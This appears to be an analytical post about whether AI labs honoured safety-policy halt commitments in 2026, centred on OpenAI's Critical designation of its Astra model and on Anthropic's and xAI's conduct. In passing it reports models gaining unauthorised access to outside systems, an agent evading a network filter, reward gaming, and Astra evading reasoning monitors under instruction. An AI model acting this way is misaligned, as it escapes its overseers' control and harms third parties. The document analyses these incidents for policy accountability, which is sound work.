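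On 7 August OpenAI said only that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. Under Anthropic's old policy, that uncertainty would have counted as crossing the threshold, but OpenAI's framework has no such rule for halting. It does require extra safeguards during development if OpenAI forecasts that a model will become Critical, which fits what the company did in August.

OpenAI also never announced when it finished specifying a Critical standard. The 7 August post lists measures such as encrypting the model's weights and restricting its network access. The 18 August post describes security and monitoring requirements in more detail. OpenAI published "Path to Astra" on the day it classified Astra as Critical. The paper has a section on the safeguards required for Critical capabilities, which covers both misuse by criminals and harmful actions the model takes by itself.

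If Astra became Critical only on 1 September, the clause never required a halt, because the standard was ready by then. If Astra was already Critical on 7 August and that day's list of measures counts as the standard, the halt could have ended almost immediately, and pausing only the insecure work was the right response. But if Astra was Critical on 7 August and the standard was not complete until 1 September, OpenAI should have stopped all development for 25 days but did not.

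The last reading is more plausible than OpenAI's timeline suggests. A model has its abilities before the company finishes assessing them, and tests in early August had already shown large advances in hacking. OpenAI restarted its largest RL run, for future versions of Astra, four days before it designated Astra Critical. But OpenAI kept training and testing Astra in August, so the model it designated in September may have been more capable than the one it first assessed.

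The best verdict is that the halt clause never verifiably came into force. OpenAI did not openly suspend the commitment, since it announced no exception and did not cite its marginal-risk clause in the three posts. An outsider can't prove a breach without knowing both dates. But OpenAI should not get credit for carrying out the promised halt, because pausing some of the work on a model does not halt its development.

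### How much depended on OpenAI's judgement

The evidence for the designation could have supported a different decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra looked for unknown flaws in a widely used browser. Experts supervised but gave no advice. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and after 12 more hours it could attack the official release. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user's account and took control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

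Irregular, an outside security company, also tested Astra. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited these last two results as a reason to leave Astra at High, since one way to reach the Critical level is to find and exploit flaws in "many hardened" systems.

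OpenAI deserves credit for not doing so. But it had much less to lose from the decision in September than it would have had a month earlier, because it now considered its safeguards ready. By 1 September a finding of Critical no longer threatened to stop OpenAI's work, so its assessors were presumably under less of the pressure that Karnofsky described.

OpenAI also judged whether the safeguards were good enough. Its framework says the company will choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. In "Path to Astra", OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. Both results are large improvements, but OpenAI does not state a pass mark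 that outsiders could compare them with.

One safeguard, OpenAI's monitoring of the reasoning its models write before they act, had also become less reliable in some respects. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the internal monitors when researchers instruct it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It released Astra anyway because it judged that all its safeguards together reduced the risk enough.

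OpenAI was still working on the expected rewrite of its framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and two weeks later it applied the old threshold to Astra. It is also disputed whether the team responsible for such assessments still exists. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

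### Anthropic paused without a promise to do so

Anthropic's pauses followed incidents involving its own models. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company then paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also paused the riskier RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Most RL training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better monitoring system. Anthropic told Axios that the pauses gave it time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen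 its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

In its post, Anthropic presents these pauses as decisions to put safety before speed and does not attribute any of them to a capability threshold or to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The pauses were also much narrower than the delay to all development that its current policy would require in some competitive situations, because Anthropic stopped particular kinds of training and testing, not work on a whole model.

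Anthropic had made similar decisions before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. That spring it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. None of these was the kind of halt that a halt commitment describes, but the company gave up time and product work for safety when no clause required it to.

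Its conduct therefore counts against the simple prediction from the ratings that a company which deletes its promise to pause will stop pausing. It doesn't show that the deletion was harmless, because most of these measures lasted days or weeks, whereas Karnofsky feared that the old promise could require a pause of several years.

Outsiders also learned of the training pause late. In mid-August, according to Axios, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. The pause in its riskier RL environments was probably under way by then, but Anthropic did not disclose it until 31 August. Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second leading lab to reveal such a pause. Other companies may have paused training without disclosing it, so a count of known pauses could be too low.

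### A broader pause, and a broken promise at xAI

OpenAI paused again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that an AI agent had evaded a network filter during training on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, September 2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer.

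The September pause was broader than the one in August, though OpenAI had less reason to pause under the halt clause because it had by then specified its safeguards for Critical models. If there is evidence that safeguards are failing, the framework requires OpenAI to check that evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but not to halt. OpenAI therefore went further than its written commitment required, though in August it had arguably done less than it promised.

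OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version of the model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described such delays as part of the company's normal practice and said that a model now needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, and from there to release. This could make holding back a model more routine, but the wording still leaves the company discretion, since its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group.

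xAI provides a case in the other direction, because it released Grok 4 without a model card reporting the test results it had promised to share. Publishing a document costs far less than stopping a training run, and anyone could see that it was missing. A company that breaks an easy, visible promise gives outsiders reason to doubt a harder one. Still, the case concerns reporting, not halting, and a company might neglect paperwork but take a dangerous model seriously.

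The missing model card couldn't lower xAI's 50% from SaferAI for halting, since that score depends only on the policy.

### Why so few cases prove little

Suppose that pausing had nothing to do with SaferAI's scores, and that two of the twelve companies paused at random. Four of the twelve have the top score of 50% for halting. The chance that both companies would come from those four is:

4/12 × 3/11 = 1/11, or about 9%

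This is weaker evidence that the scores predict conduct than it may seem, because by the time Anthropic paused training in the summer, it had removed the clause that earned its 50%. That leaves only OpenAI, and a company picked at random has a one-in-three chance of having a top score. If we use the 25% that SaferAI's appendix still lists for OpenAI, even this match disappears.

Both companies also train some of the most capable models in the world, and both had just discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. A company with weaker models might never have to decide whether to pause, whatever its policy says. Because the two companies have the same score in SaferAI's main results, comparing them can't show whether a stronger clause leads to a longer pause.

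The incidents explain the timing better than the policy clauses do. OpenAI dates its two-week training pause from the Hugging Face incident, and its disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin the investigation that uncovered Anthropic's own incidents. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the incident had started a broader change in how the labs thought about scaling safely. OpenAI has said its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, and gives the Astra results as another reason for slowing down. That is credible for the restrictions of 7 August, which apply only to Astra and came the day after the company concluded it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

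Security failures could have forced a pause even at a company with no safety policy. Once OpenAI knew that its models could escape from its research systems, continuing as before would have risked another attack on a third party. Fixing the systems first was also in its commercial interest.

The companies also faced pressure from staff and politicians. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. An article on US Representative Lieu's office website reported in August that lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might dislike another break-in more than a delayed product.

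The clause may have affected what OpenAI disclosed more than what it stopped. The framework gave the company a defined level to report, and gave Calvin and Johnson a definite question to ask in July. It is harder to find any work that OpenAI stopped only because of the clause. A better test would be a company reaching its threshold when stopping was expensive and it had no recent incident to explain.

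The incidents also showed that safety tests can miss a danger. In a later analysis of its own cases, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. A strict halt clause would not have helped if its trigger depended on those checks.

### No new scores so far

The published ratings do not yet cover these events. The most recent, the AI Safety Index, came out in July, before either company had disclosed a training pause. The latest editions from METR, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch are older.

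Scores might not change much under the current methods. OpenAI applied the same framework throughout August, so METR would record the same commitment, and SaferAI would have no new text to score. The AI Safety Index can consider conduct, but it has no indicator for whether a company stopped when its policy required it to. Commitment trackers are better suited to this case, but they would first need OpenAI to say when Astra reached the Critical level and when the standard for that level was complete.
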